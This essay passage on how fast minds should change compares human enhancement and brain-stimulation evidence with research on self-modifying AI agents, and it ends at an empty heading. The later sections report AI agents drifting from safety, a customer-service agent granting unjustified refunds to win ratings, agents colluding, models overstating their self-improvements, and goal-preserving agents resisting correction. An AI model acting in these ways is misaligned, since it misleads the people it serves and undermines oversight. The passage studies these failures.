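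Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the comparison with the American survey was rough because that survey used a different test, and that the concert experiment was unfair because people know what has become of a band they loved ten years ago, including its bad albums. He also pointed out that a single guess can hide an expectation of change. If Ruth is sure that music will matter either two points more or two points less to her in ten years, and thinks the two equally likely, her best single guess is that it will matter as much as it does now. A researcher would then record her as expecting no change. The original study had partly dealt with this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what way. They too expected less change than they remembered.

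Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 American adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. Only 36% had expected too little change, while about 38% were right and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that ups and downs had cancelled out in the averages, and that individuals had changed more than they expected. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found the same when they ignored direction, with people expecting to move by 0.82 points and actually moving by 0.97. But they thought direction was important, since younger and middle-aged people had expected too much improvement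 and the oldest too much decline. The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the result. The gap of 0.15 points is modest, and it concerns life satisfaction, which is not a value.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) came closer to what Ruth needs to know. It followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, and measured values as well as personality. People underestimated how much they would change, and the error came mainly from those who got worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but dropped by 12 on average. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of almost 8 points and gained 13. People seem willing to imagine becoming kinder or more diligent, but not becoming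 less so.

Noise may also account for part of this. An unreliable test will show change in people who have stayed the same, but a prediction made at the same sitting as the original answers doesn't have that problem. The only measure on which people didn't underestimate change was a ten-item personality test, which was also more reliable than the five-item version. The size of the illusion is therefore uncertain.

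Its existence is easier to accept because people misjudge change in other ways too. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90. They put personality traits among the things that change least, below health, income and self-esteem. But surveys of 166,971 people in four countries found that average personality changes about as much as many of those other things, and sometimes more.

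If Ruth underestimates ordinary change, especially decline, we should trust her forecast of what an alteration will do to her less than the records of people who have already had it. A guardian could show her those records before she agreed to it.

### Which changes make someone a different person?

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people how much different changes would alter who someone is. The imagined cases included a pill that alters one part of a person's mind and an old friend met again after decades. People judged that changes in moral traits, such as honesty or cruelty, altered a person more than the loss of memories, perception or personal tastes.

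Their next study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveyed 248 relatives and partners of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages conduct and sympathy early on, Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly impairs movement. Families of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else. Moral change was the main reason, and memory loss by itself had no measurable effect. The more the patient seemed a different person, the more the relationship had suffered.

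These diseases usually take years, so the families had time to adapt, yet many still felt that they had lost the person. If Ruth gradually lost her concern for her brother, he could feel the same way. The findings also count against treating all psychological connections alike, as the calculation of Ruth's surviving connections did. But they concern how people judge identity, so they can't settle whether the patient really was someone else.

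People also judge improvement and decline differently. Molouki and colleagues cite experiments by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, who found that people attribute another person's improvements, but not declines, to that person's "true self". In a 2015 experiment, the philosopher Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after a brain injury. People were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person if he had gone from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind.

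This is awkward for a guardian that relies on Ruth's friends to judge whether she is still herself. They would probably raise the alarm if she became callous. But if she gave up visiting her brother to work for a thousand strangers in greater need, friends who admired the change might say she had finally become her true self. The guardian would do better to ask them what she has stopped doing.

### Changing a mind with a current

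The best human evidence on fast changes in values comes from deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device under the skin, usually in the chest. The device sends regular electrical pulses that alter the activity of brain circuits near the electrodes. Doctors can adjust the strength and timing of the pulses from outside the body, or switch them off. They use the treatment most often for Parkinson's disease, when drugs cause intolerable side effects or no longer control movement reliably. They have also tried it for psychiatric illnesses such as obsessive-compulsive disorder.

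Deep brain stimulation can change a person's mood within seconds. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression who began to weep and speak of despair moments after her doctors turned on one of the electrode's contacts. She recovered less than 90 seconds after they turned it off. The doctors knew at once what had caused the change in her mood because they were watching her and had changed only one thing.

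A change in taste took longer to appear. Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys reported in 2014 on a Dutch man who was treated with stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music and had liked the Rolling Stones best. About half a year after the treatment began, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and from then on listened to almost nothing else. When the device's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Ruth might be pleased to gain a new love of music, but the case shows that a setting can have unexpected effects months after treatment begins.

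Albert Leentjens and colleagues published the hardest case in 2004. Stimulation relieved a Dutch man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. His doctors could find no setting that helped his movement without causing mania. With the device off, he was calm and able to reason but confined to bed. They asked him in that state what he wanted, and he chose to have it switched on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His choice meets one of the tests for telling growth from drift, since he approved of the treatment during a break from it. But it doesn't show that he endorsed the mania, which he accepted so that he could move.

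Switching off the current doesn't undo everything. It would not have paid this man's debts, and a patient whose marriage ended during a manic episode would still be divorced. Many patients also can't stop the treatment for long, because their symptoms return. If Ruth came to depend on an alteration for her work or her health, she might be unable to reverse it even if she were free to.

### Patients who felt unlike themselves

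Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 29 patients before deep brain stimulation surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. The patients moved much better, their quality of life had improved and their thinking had not significantly changed. Yet 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. There was conflict in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to their jobs.

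The current may not have caused all of this. The patients had arranged their lives around an illness, and many of their partners had become carers. When the illness suddenly receded, both needed new roles. Doctors also tend to reduce Parkinson's drugs after the operation, and those drugs affect motivation and impulsiveness. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate these causes. Still, it is a warning for Ruth that a change can give people exactly what they asked for and disrupt their closest relationships. If she found a treatment for her brother, he might no longer need her to look after him, and the two of them would have to work out a new relationship.

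Recent reviews find such estrangement less common. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, from December 2025, concludes that changes in personality or identity are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary. It adds that many patients regard them as part of getting better. This seems to conflict with the figure of 19 patients out of 29, but the studies may be counting different things. A patient who says she feels strange may have the same personality scores as before. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, another review from 2025, points out that researchers have no agreed definition of personality.

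The evidence is also weaker than the amount of writing about it suggests. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* gathered 77 publications from the past ten years, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies and only 2 contained quantitative data. For Parkinson's disease, *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* calls the existing results inconsistent. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, still considered it unclear whether stimulation affects personality. They asked 32 patients, 17 of whom had stimulation, and a close relative of each to rate how the patient had changed. Including relatives makes sense because people can judge themselves poorly, but all the ratings relied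 on memory.

### Would a slower change have helped?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so the only evidence is indirect. A proper trial would bring two groups of patients to the same final stimulation setting, one within days and the other over many months, and then ask the patients and their families whether the patients still seemed like themselves.

Some of the evidence from deep brain stimulation favours spacing changes out. Stimulation can stop a tremor within seconds, but it may take weeks or months to relieve obsessive-compulsive disorder or dystonia, a disorder of muscle contractions. Doctors who adjusted the current every day would not know which setting had produced the result. Even several months can be too short a wait to reveal every effect, as the case of the man who came to like Johnny Cash's music shows.

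On the other hand, doctors already tend to raise the current in steps over weeks or months after the operation. If they did so for Schüpbach's patients, it was not enough to prevent the estrangement, which many still felt a year and a half later. A slower increase might have given the couples more time to adapt, but it would also have left the patients disabled for longer, and the couples might have had the same arguments later.

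Preparation and support look more promising, though here too the evidence is mostly clinical experience. According to *Weak transhumanism*, Schüpbach and colleagues recommended psychological support before and after surgery. The December 2025 review advises doctors to watch patients carefully, adjust the settings and keep following them up. This takes time, but a guardian could require it without limiting how much anyone may change in a year. For instance, it could forbid a second alteration until people who know the person well have reported on the first.

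These patients are an imperfect guide to what would happen to Ruth. They were ill, and most wanted to recover abilities they had lost, so some of the changes in them may have come from relief of the illness. Brennan argues that people who seek enhancement would cope better with psychological changes because they want those changes. That may be true of the changes they have in mind, but Ruth would want a better intellect, not a different attitude to her brother. The patients also gained no new intellect. They and their partners had trouble readjusting to abilities that both had once taken for granted, whereas Ruth would have abilities that neither she nor anyone she loved had ever had.

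## Software agents that rewrite themselves: theory and measurements

Patients who receive deep brain stimulation go through one or a few large changes, but researchers can put a program through a hundred rewrites, test it after each one and start again from a saved copy. Well before anyone could run such experiments, theorists asked whether a program that could rewrite itself would keep its goals.

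### Why a program might protect its goals

In the best-known answer, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will protect its goals from modification unless its designers act to prevent this. A chess program that no longer aimed to win at chess would win fewer games, so the change is bad by its present goals. Gandhi would refuse the murder pill for the same reason. Omohundro allowed for some exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

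He also expected self-improving systems to make their goals more precise. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a program that is meant to play both chess and checkers and must decide how much weight to give each. People could lose part of their values this way before any protection begins. Ruth has never decided how many rehearsals are worth one visit to her brother. If an enhanced Ruth settled on an exact figure and defended it forever, she would be protecting a value that the original Ruth never quite had.

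### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument in mathematical form. Their agents have a utility function, a rule that gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. An agent rates a plan by adding up the scores it expects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. It can also replace its utility function at any time. Whether it does so depends on which function it uses to score the future, and on whether it foresees that a new function would change its behaviour.

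A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts how a rewritten version of itself would act. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, even if it rewrites itself.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a perfect score. As an invented example, suppose the program has ten games left, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and it will win six games if it keeps trying. After the rewrite it would have no reason to play well and would win none. If we ignore the discount γ, the agents rate the two options as follows.

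| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |

The hedonistic agent counts ten perfect scores, even though it will lose every game. The ignorant agent expects to win six games whether or not it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold in general, and that a realistic agent that chooses perfectly makes only changes that are harmless by its original standards.

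An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent would rewrite itself only if it expected a definite gain. That rule would stop even the ignorant chess program from rewriting itself, because it expects 6 either way. But the rule would fail if the rewrite came with even a small bonus, as each of Gandhi's later pills did.

If Ruth judged an upgrade by how content she would be afterwards, she would be hedonistic. If she follows Agar's rule and judges it by her current attitudes, she is using the right standard, but she also has to foresee what the upgrade will do to her. If she thinks only of the chemistry she could do and assumes she will keep visiting her brother, she is ignorant in this technical sense. People who underestimate how much they will change seem prone to this mistake.

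The time between changes makes no difference to any of these results. A realistic agent could safely make a million changes in one night, while a hedonistic agent would ruin itself at the first opportunity, even after waiting a century. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what every change will do and never chooses badly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops this assumption and considers agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have values slightly different from human ones, misunderstand their environment or discount the future wrongly. In such agents, self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually spoil values that were good at the start. This might happen because an agent that makes a small mistake in choosing its successor leaves the next choice to an agent that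 is slightly worse at choosing. The number of changes then matters a great deal, but waiting between them helps only if the agent uses the time to reduce its errors.

Keeping goals perfectly also causes problems. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A person who reasoned this way would refuse to grow, but Ruth doesn't refuse, because her current values already include some wish to acquire better ones.

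### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent needs some way to tell whether a new version of itself will keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that rely on mathematical proof. In the terminology of LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" itself when it produces successors like itself, which produce successors in turn.

Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. Before building the successor, the program has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the program has to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which no consistent system can do in general.

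To see why, take an absurd claim X, such as "poisoning the reservoir is safe". Suppose the system can prove that if X has a proof, then X is true. Now take a sentence L that reads "If L has a proof, then X is true." The system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, and by combining these it can prove X.
2. By assumption, if X has a proof, then X is true. So if L has a proof, X is true.
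3. That is exactly what L states, so the system has just proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and X follows.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove that its own proofs of X are reliable only if it can already prove X. A system that could prove this for every X could therefore prove anything, including that poisoning a reservoir is safe. A system can prove that a weaker system's proofs are reliable, but if it builds only successors it can check this way, each generation must be weaker than the last, and eventually they become too weak to be useful.

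Making the changes smaller doesn't remove the obstacle, because it arises even when the successor is an exact copy. Many small steps are worse than one large one, because each generation has to give up some strength.

A software agent may not need proof that it can trust its next version. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. But a probability leaves room for error, and small errors add up over many versions.

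Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares considered a successor much more intelligent than its maker, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015). They called the problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that authors couldn't write convincing characters much smarter than themselves. An agent can't check a smarter successor's decisions one by one, because if it could work them all out, it would be just as smart. It has to trust the way the successor makes decisions.

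A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will win without predicting a single move, but only if he knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. Ruth can be fairly sure that a greatly enhanced Ruth would get whatever she wanted, but she can't infer from this whether the enhanced Ruth would want to see her brother. If Ruth took smaller steps, she could follow more of the next Ruth's reasoning, though still not that of a Ruth sixty steps away.

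### When the world turns out to be different

An agent could meet all these standards and still lose what it valued, because its goals may refer to things that it later discovers don't exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent starts with classical physics, and its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning, even though nobody has altered it.

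De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate a goal from an old picture of the world to a new one. In his example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for the translation that made the two pictures' predictions match as closely as possible. In its best result, the two ends matched the old ends, the new second and fourth positions matched the old second and third, and the new middle position was about equally likely to match either of those two. Under this translation, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

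The translation works less well for some other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, de Blanc's figures would give the second place in the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5, so a precise goal would have become slightly vague. If the corridor repeatedly turned out to be longer than expected, each new translation could make the goal vaguer.

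De Blanc observed that humans face such crises too. An enhanced Ruth might understand minds so well that she thought of her brother as a collection of processes, some of which also occur in other people. Nothing in her new understanding would correspond exactly to the person she used to love. She might decide that her brother was those processes and love him as before, or she might feel that there had never been anyone to love. Weir thinks people might reasonably care less about their own survival after learning that it is only a matter of continuity. Those who do have had a crisis of this kind.

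Learning slowly probably helps a little. De Blanc wanted nearly identical pictures of the world to translate almost perfectly into each other, so a gradually changing picture should be easier to translate at each stage, though the losses may add up. But some discoveries can't be divided into small steps. Ruth would either believe the new account of minds or not, and a guardian that limited changes to her brain would not stop her from reading about it.

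### Measuring drift

Today's self-modifying agents are mostly built on language models, which have no explicit utility function. Training gives a model tendencies, such as refusing to help with crimes, and these are spread across billions of numbers called weights. An agent built on the model may update the weights, its written instructions, its memory of past tasks, or its tools. Researchers have measured how the model's tendencies change as the agent makes these updates.

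The most direct evidence that drift grows with the number of updates comes from changes to weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps on problems the models had set themselves. Every ten steps, they tested how safely the models responded to a standard set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually throughout, although the self-generated problems in such training need not contain anything harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains that such damage is hard to repair because an update's effects may be spread across the weights and later versions inherit them.

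Memory can have a similar effect while the weights stay the same. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied whether models would run code to help with hard mathematics problems. Using this tool cost more than answering directly but made a correct answer more likely. They tested a small Qwen model, two copies of it trained to use the tool by the standard methods DPO and GRPO, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Before each test, the models built up experience of easy problems that they could usually solve without the tool. The table shows how often the models used the tool on the hard problems.

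| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| Round 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| Round 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| Round 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| Round 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
| Round 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 47.1% |

Han and colleagues describe a tipping point and place the sharpest drop between the second and third rounds. But their figures show the largest fall for every model in the first or second round, followed by a slower decline or a levelling off, so the experiment is better evidence of steady erosion than of sudden collapse. The two trained copies also lost more accuracy than the original and ended up below it, so the habit that training had added was not very secure. However, using a tool is hardly a value, and skipping it was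 sensible on the easy problems.

Other changes were sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for a hundred rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. In the preceding rounds it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The tests found the problem soon after it began, but nothing in the first fifty rounds gave any warning.

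A change that looks small or harmless can also have a large effect. In another experiment by the same researchers, an automatic process spent twenty rounds redesigning how an agent wrote code. The best design had the model try three times and combined the results. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, even when it was the most harmful.

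In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own instructions in 54 separate runs, starting from a blank page. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about three versions on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, almost never stopped, so Stroganov let one run continue to version 101. Around 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, and the model kept describing its changes as major advances. But a judge that compared answers from before and after 20 of the changes, without knowing which was which, had no reliable preference in any pair.

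A guardian that judged updates by the size of the edit would have flagged GPT-4o's endless rewording and missed the refund. It would have to measure changes in behaviour instead, which it can do only after the update or on a copy.

In Stroganov's experiment, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the instructions in most runs of every model and remained after many rewrites. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how the models behaved. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped at least one of four core values that an earlier version had mentioned. The models also assessed their own progress poorly. In a similar comparison, the judge preferred GPT-5.1's answers from before a change eight times and those from after it three times. None of the models' 631 notes on their own improvements mentioned that a single test might mislead them. Ruth and her friends could make the same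 mistake if they approved each alteration after one good week.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 short statements of human values from Schwartz's theory and had it improve its own programs over fifteen sessions. When the researchers restored the same statement before each session, agents told to value openness to change did better than agents given no values, and agents told to value conservation did worse. These differences narrowed when the agents could revise their own statements. The initial values seem to have lost some of their influence, although the researchers compared performance, not the values themselves.

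### Inheriting someone else's drift

Agents do not always drift from their goals over a long run of steps. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues tested agents that traded shares for a simulated fund while news and messages urged them towards a different goal. They found that all the agents drifted more over long periods and under pressure, partly because the agents increasingly copied patterns in their own records. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its goal of making a profit.

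Then the researchers had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and several continued drifting the same way. In a related test, the agent had to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to making a profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the first ten steps of the second, then a newer model took over. Drift was worse when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16, and only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to its proper goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the environmental shares they had inherited.

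Ruth could be in a similar position. After fifty years of gradual change, she might suddenly realise that she had neglected her brother, sincerely want to make up for it, and still keep all the commitments she had made in the meantime.

Other agents can also lead an agent away from its intended behaviour. Han and colleagues put eight copies of a model in a game where collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. Training had made them less willing to collude, but when only two or four colluders were needed, collusion spread over three rounds as the agents saw it work. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. Changing alongside other people could protect Ruth's relationships, but if neglecting relatives turned out to be profitable, her neighbours might learn to do it from one another.

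### Undoing a change

One supposed advantage of slow change is that people can reverse it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's self-description at first said it was careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive action, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original. A second model scored the agent's decisiveness on five difficult business decisions. The score was 2.0 at first, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

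This was a small test, but the result makes sense because the memories had formed under the changed description, and restoring the text did not change them. Tallam concludes that a delay in reviewing changes is a risk. If so, long gaps between alterations help only when somebody checks the results early in the gap.

None of these experiments directly tests the effect of pace, since none kept the total change the same and varied only the size of the steps. They suggest that drift depends heavily on what an agent experiences and what it is rewarded for. Repeated updates tend to make drift worse when they all push in the same direction. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% loss of safety per generation, too small for any single check to detect, compounds to a loss of about 40% after fifty generations, much as Ruth's risk did over fifty steps.

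### What carries over to people

Ruth has no written utility function, so nobody could lock her values in a file and restore them every morning, as Liang and colleagues did with their agents. Her love for her brother is more like a tendency in a model's weights, in that it shows in what she does and a change aimed at her chemistry could weaken it without anyone intending it. Her doctors also couldn't test a hundred copies of her, or return her to last year's version without destroying everything she had done since.

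In some ways Ruth is better off than the software. The models had little reason to preserve what they lost, while Ruth has a brother who calls and a quartet that expects her on Thursdays. Han and colleagues' agents drifted because their experience consisted only of easy problems. Ordinary life keeps reminding Ruth why she values her brother, as long as she doesn't arrange it to avoid those reminders. The danger is greatest if she keeps only the changes that improve her work, because her attachments would then have no influence on which changes survive.

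### Keeping the guardian's values stable

The guardian has a harder task than Ruth, because it must keep its own values while supervising people who may become cleverer every year. It might eventually fail to understand them if it never changed, but if it improved itself, it would have to trust successors it could not fully predict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that when an AI revises its method of improvement, any assurance about the old method has to be checked again, because the revision may have relaxed the standards for accepting later changes. How well safeguards would last through many such revisions is still unknown.

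A guardian that was too good at keeping its goals would also be dangerous. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would resist correction by the people it was meant to serve, which would be disastrous if its first idea of their values was wrong. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) raises the related worry that an AI which regarded its successor as another self might have a reason to reproduce itself in the successor rather than build what people had asked for.

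The guardian could use some of the safeguards that Ruth can't. It could test each new version on thousands of past decisions before putting it in charge. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, measures drift from the original model rather than from the previous version. Comparing against the original would have stopped Gandhi at the sixth pill. The guardian could also regularly reload its values from a copy it couldn't edit.

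Tallam's experiment shows why reloading might not be enough, since the guardian would still have its memories. Suppose it once let someone exceed the speed limit, and that person was delighted and unharmed. Like the customer service agent after its first refund, the guardian might start granting exceptions because they pleased people, while its written values stayed the same. Someone outside the guardian would have to check what it had been allowing.

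## What a guardian's speed limit could look like, and the case against one

A guardian can make exceptions only if it has a rule, but the rule does not have to be a ban. The guardian could do as little as tell Ruth what happened to people who had the same alteration, or as much as hold all of humanity to one pace. The table lists seven possibilities, from least to most restrictive.

| Rule | What the guardian must measure | Who could evade it |
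|---|---|---|
| Information only: the guardian publishes what happened to earlier patients | How those patients fared over many years | Nobody needs to, since anyone can ignore it |
| Forecast of regret before each step | How this particular person will respond | People whose alteration leaves them unable to regret it |
| Waiting period between alterations | Dates | People who pack many changes into one operation |
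| Renewed consent at each step | Whether the person understands the step and is free from pressure | People whose last alteration made them want the next one |
| Stored earlier self, with power to restore it | How far the person has moved, and how to undo it | People who talk their way out, or whose alterations nobody can reverse |
| Cap on step size, relative to the person | The size of each change in each person | People who take many small steps in quick succession |
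| Cap on total speed for everyone | Every change in everyone's mind | Users of secret clinics, and whoever controls the guardian |

A waiting period is easy to enforce because the guardian needs only a record of when each operation took place. But it treats a slightly better memory for faces the same as a complete redesign. A cap on the size of each change avoids this, and Brennan's scheme is a strict version that measures each person from early childhood. The two rules work best together, as a speed limit for one person, because a waiting period alone allows very large changes and a cap alone allows many small ones in quick succession.

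Extending that limit to everyone makes the guardian's job much harder, because it would have to look for unreported alterations and decide what counts as an alteration. Ruth, for example, might leave her brain alone and wear a device that does most of her chemistry for her. People would switch to such devices if the limit ignored them, but a limit that included them would regulate much of ordinary life.

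### One application under three rules

Suppose Ruth applies for a single operation that would triple her ability to solve chemistry problems, so she can look for a treatment for her brother. The figures that follow are invented.

Under the forecast rule, the guardian consults the records of 400 similar people. Two years after the operation, 90 of them saw much less of their closest relatives, and 60 of those 90 didn't mind. If the guardian counts only the 30 who regretted this, it will tell Ruth that her risk is 7.5%. If it counts all 90, it will tell her 22.5%. Ruth needs the higher figure, because it includes everyone who lost what she wants to keep. She might still go ahead, but she could arrange her brother's care first, or ask about a smaller operation.

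Under the stored-self rule, she can have the operation at once. Beforehand she records what her brother means to her, and authorises the guardian to restore her if she goes three months without visiting him. If she stopped visiting in the first year, she would lose fairly little by being restored. But suppose she stops at fifty, when she has found half of the treatment, trained a dozen students and married a man who has only known the enhanced Ruth. The guardian would have to operate on a competent woman against her will and destroy much of what she had done in ten years. The power to restore her should therefore probably lapse after a year or two.

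Under a universal cap of 2% a year, Ruth would take about 55 years to triple her ability, and she would be 95 by then. At 5% a year, it would take between 22 and 23 years. If her brother has thirty years to live, under the lower cap he will die before she reaches the ability she wanted, and the cap doesn't ensure that she will still be visiting him when he dies.

### Proposals for buying time

The proposals closest to a speed limit are about dangerous technology in general. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it the goals of ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it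 would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its own intelligence rapidly, so the guardian itself would have a speed limit. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows that people might build it either to delay the Singularity until they understood it better or to prevent it forever.

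One of the Nanny's goals would probably restrict human enhancement, though Goertzel was not writing about how fast people should change. The Nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and people cleverer than it would be a serious threat. It would have reason to keep Ruth well below its own level whether or not she still loved her brother. This limit would protect the Nanny's control, and any protection it gave her values would be accidental.

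According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making such a system safe would require solving most of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks it would be much easier, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals while radically changing itself. That removes one hard problem, but its designers would still have to choose the right goals, and if they chose wrong, the Nanny could act on those goals for 200 years.

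The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is worth doing before taking irreversible steps. It resembles Yudkowsky's breathing space but could last far longer. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes MacAskill's picture of perhaps ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained that he would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and each only until people had judged its risk acceptable. Redesigning human minds overnight would presumably count as radical. It is less clear that any one of Ruth's small alterations would count, even if a hundred years of them led to the same mind.

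The post that Ord was commenting on, Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), is more pessimistic. Dai argues that humans need more than time to think, because they are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and unaware of how bad they are. He expects these flaws to be hard to fix even with enhanced intelligence. He hopes that people have somehow made progress over a very long period, and might continue if nobody gains the power to derail it. If he is right, tripling Ruth's ability in chemistry would not make her a much better judge of what to become next. But people with the same flaws would also have to design the guardian.

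MacAskill's more recent work, at the research organisation Forethought, is about keeping options open after advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still benefit from a good education, and a society that doesn't know which future is best can still preserve a wide range of them and help people reflect on their values. For Ruth, this supports making changes reversible more clearly than it supports making them slow. A change that permanently ended her interest in her brother would close off an option, however slowly it happened. A rule that kept her from ever becoming much cleverer would also close one off.

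MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with a short pause. The country leading in AI might stop frontier development for a month, then decide each month whether to extend the pause, based on what people had learned by then. A guardian could do the same with enhancement. It might forbid large leaps for a year while it followed volunteers who had taken small ones, then ask people whether they wanted to extend the ban for another year.

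### The argument from competition

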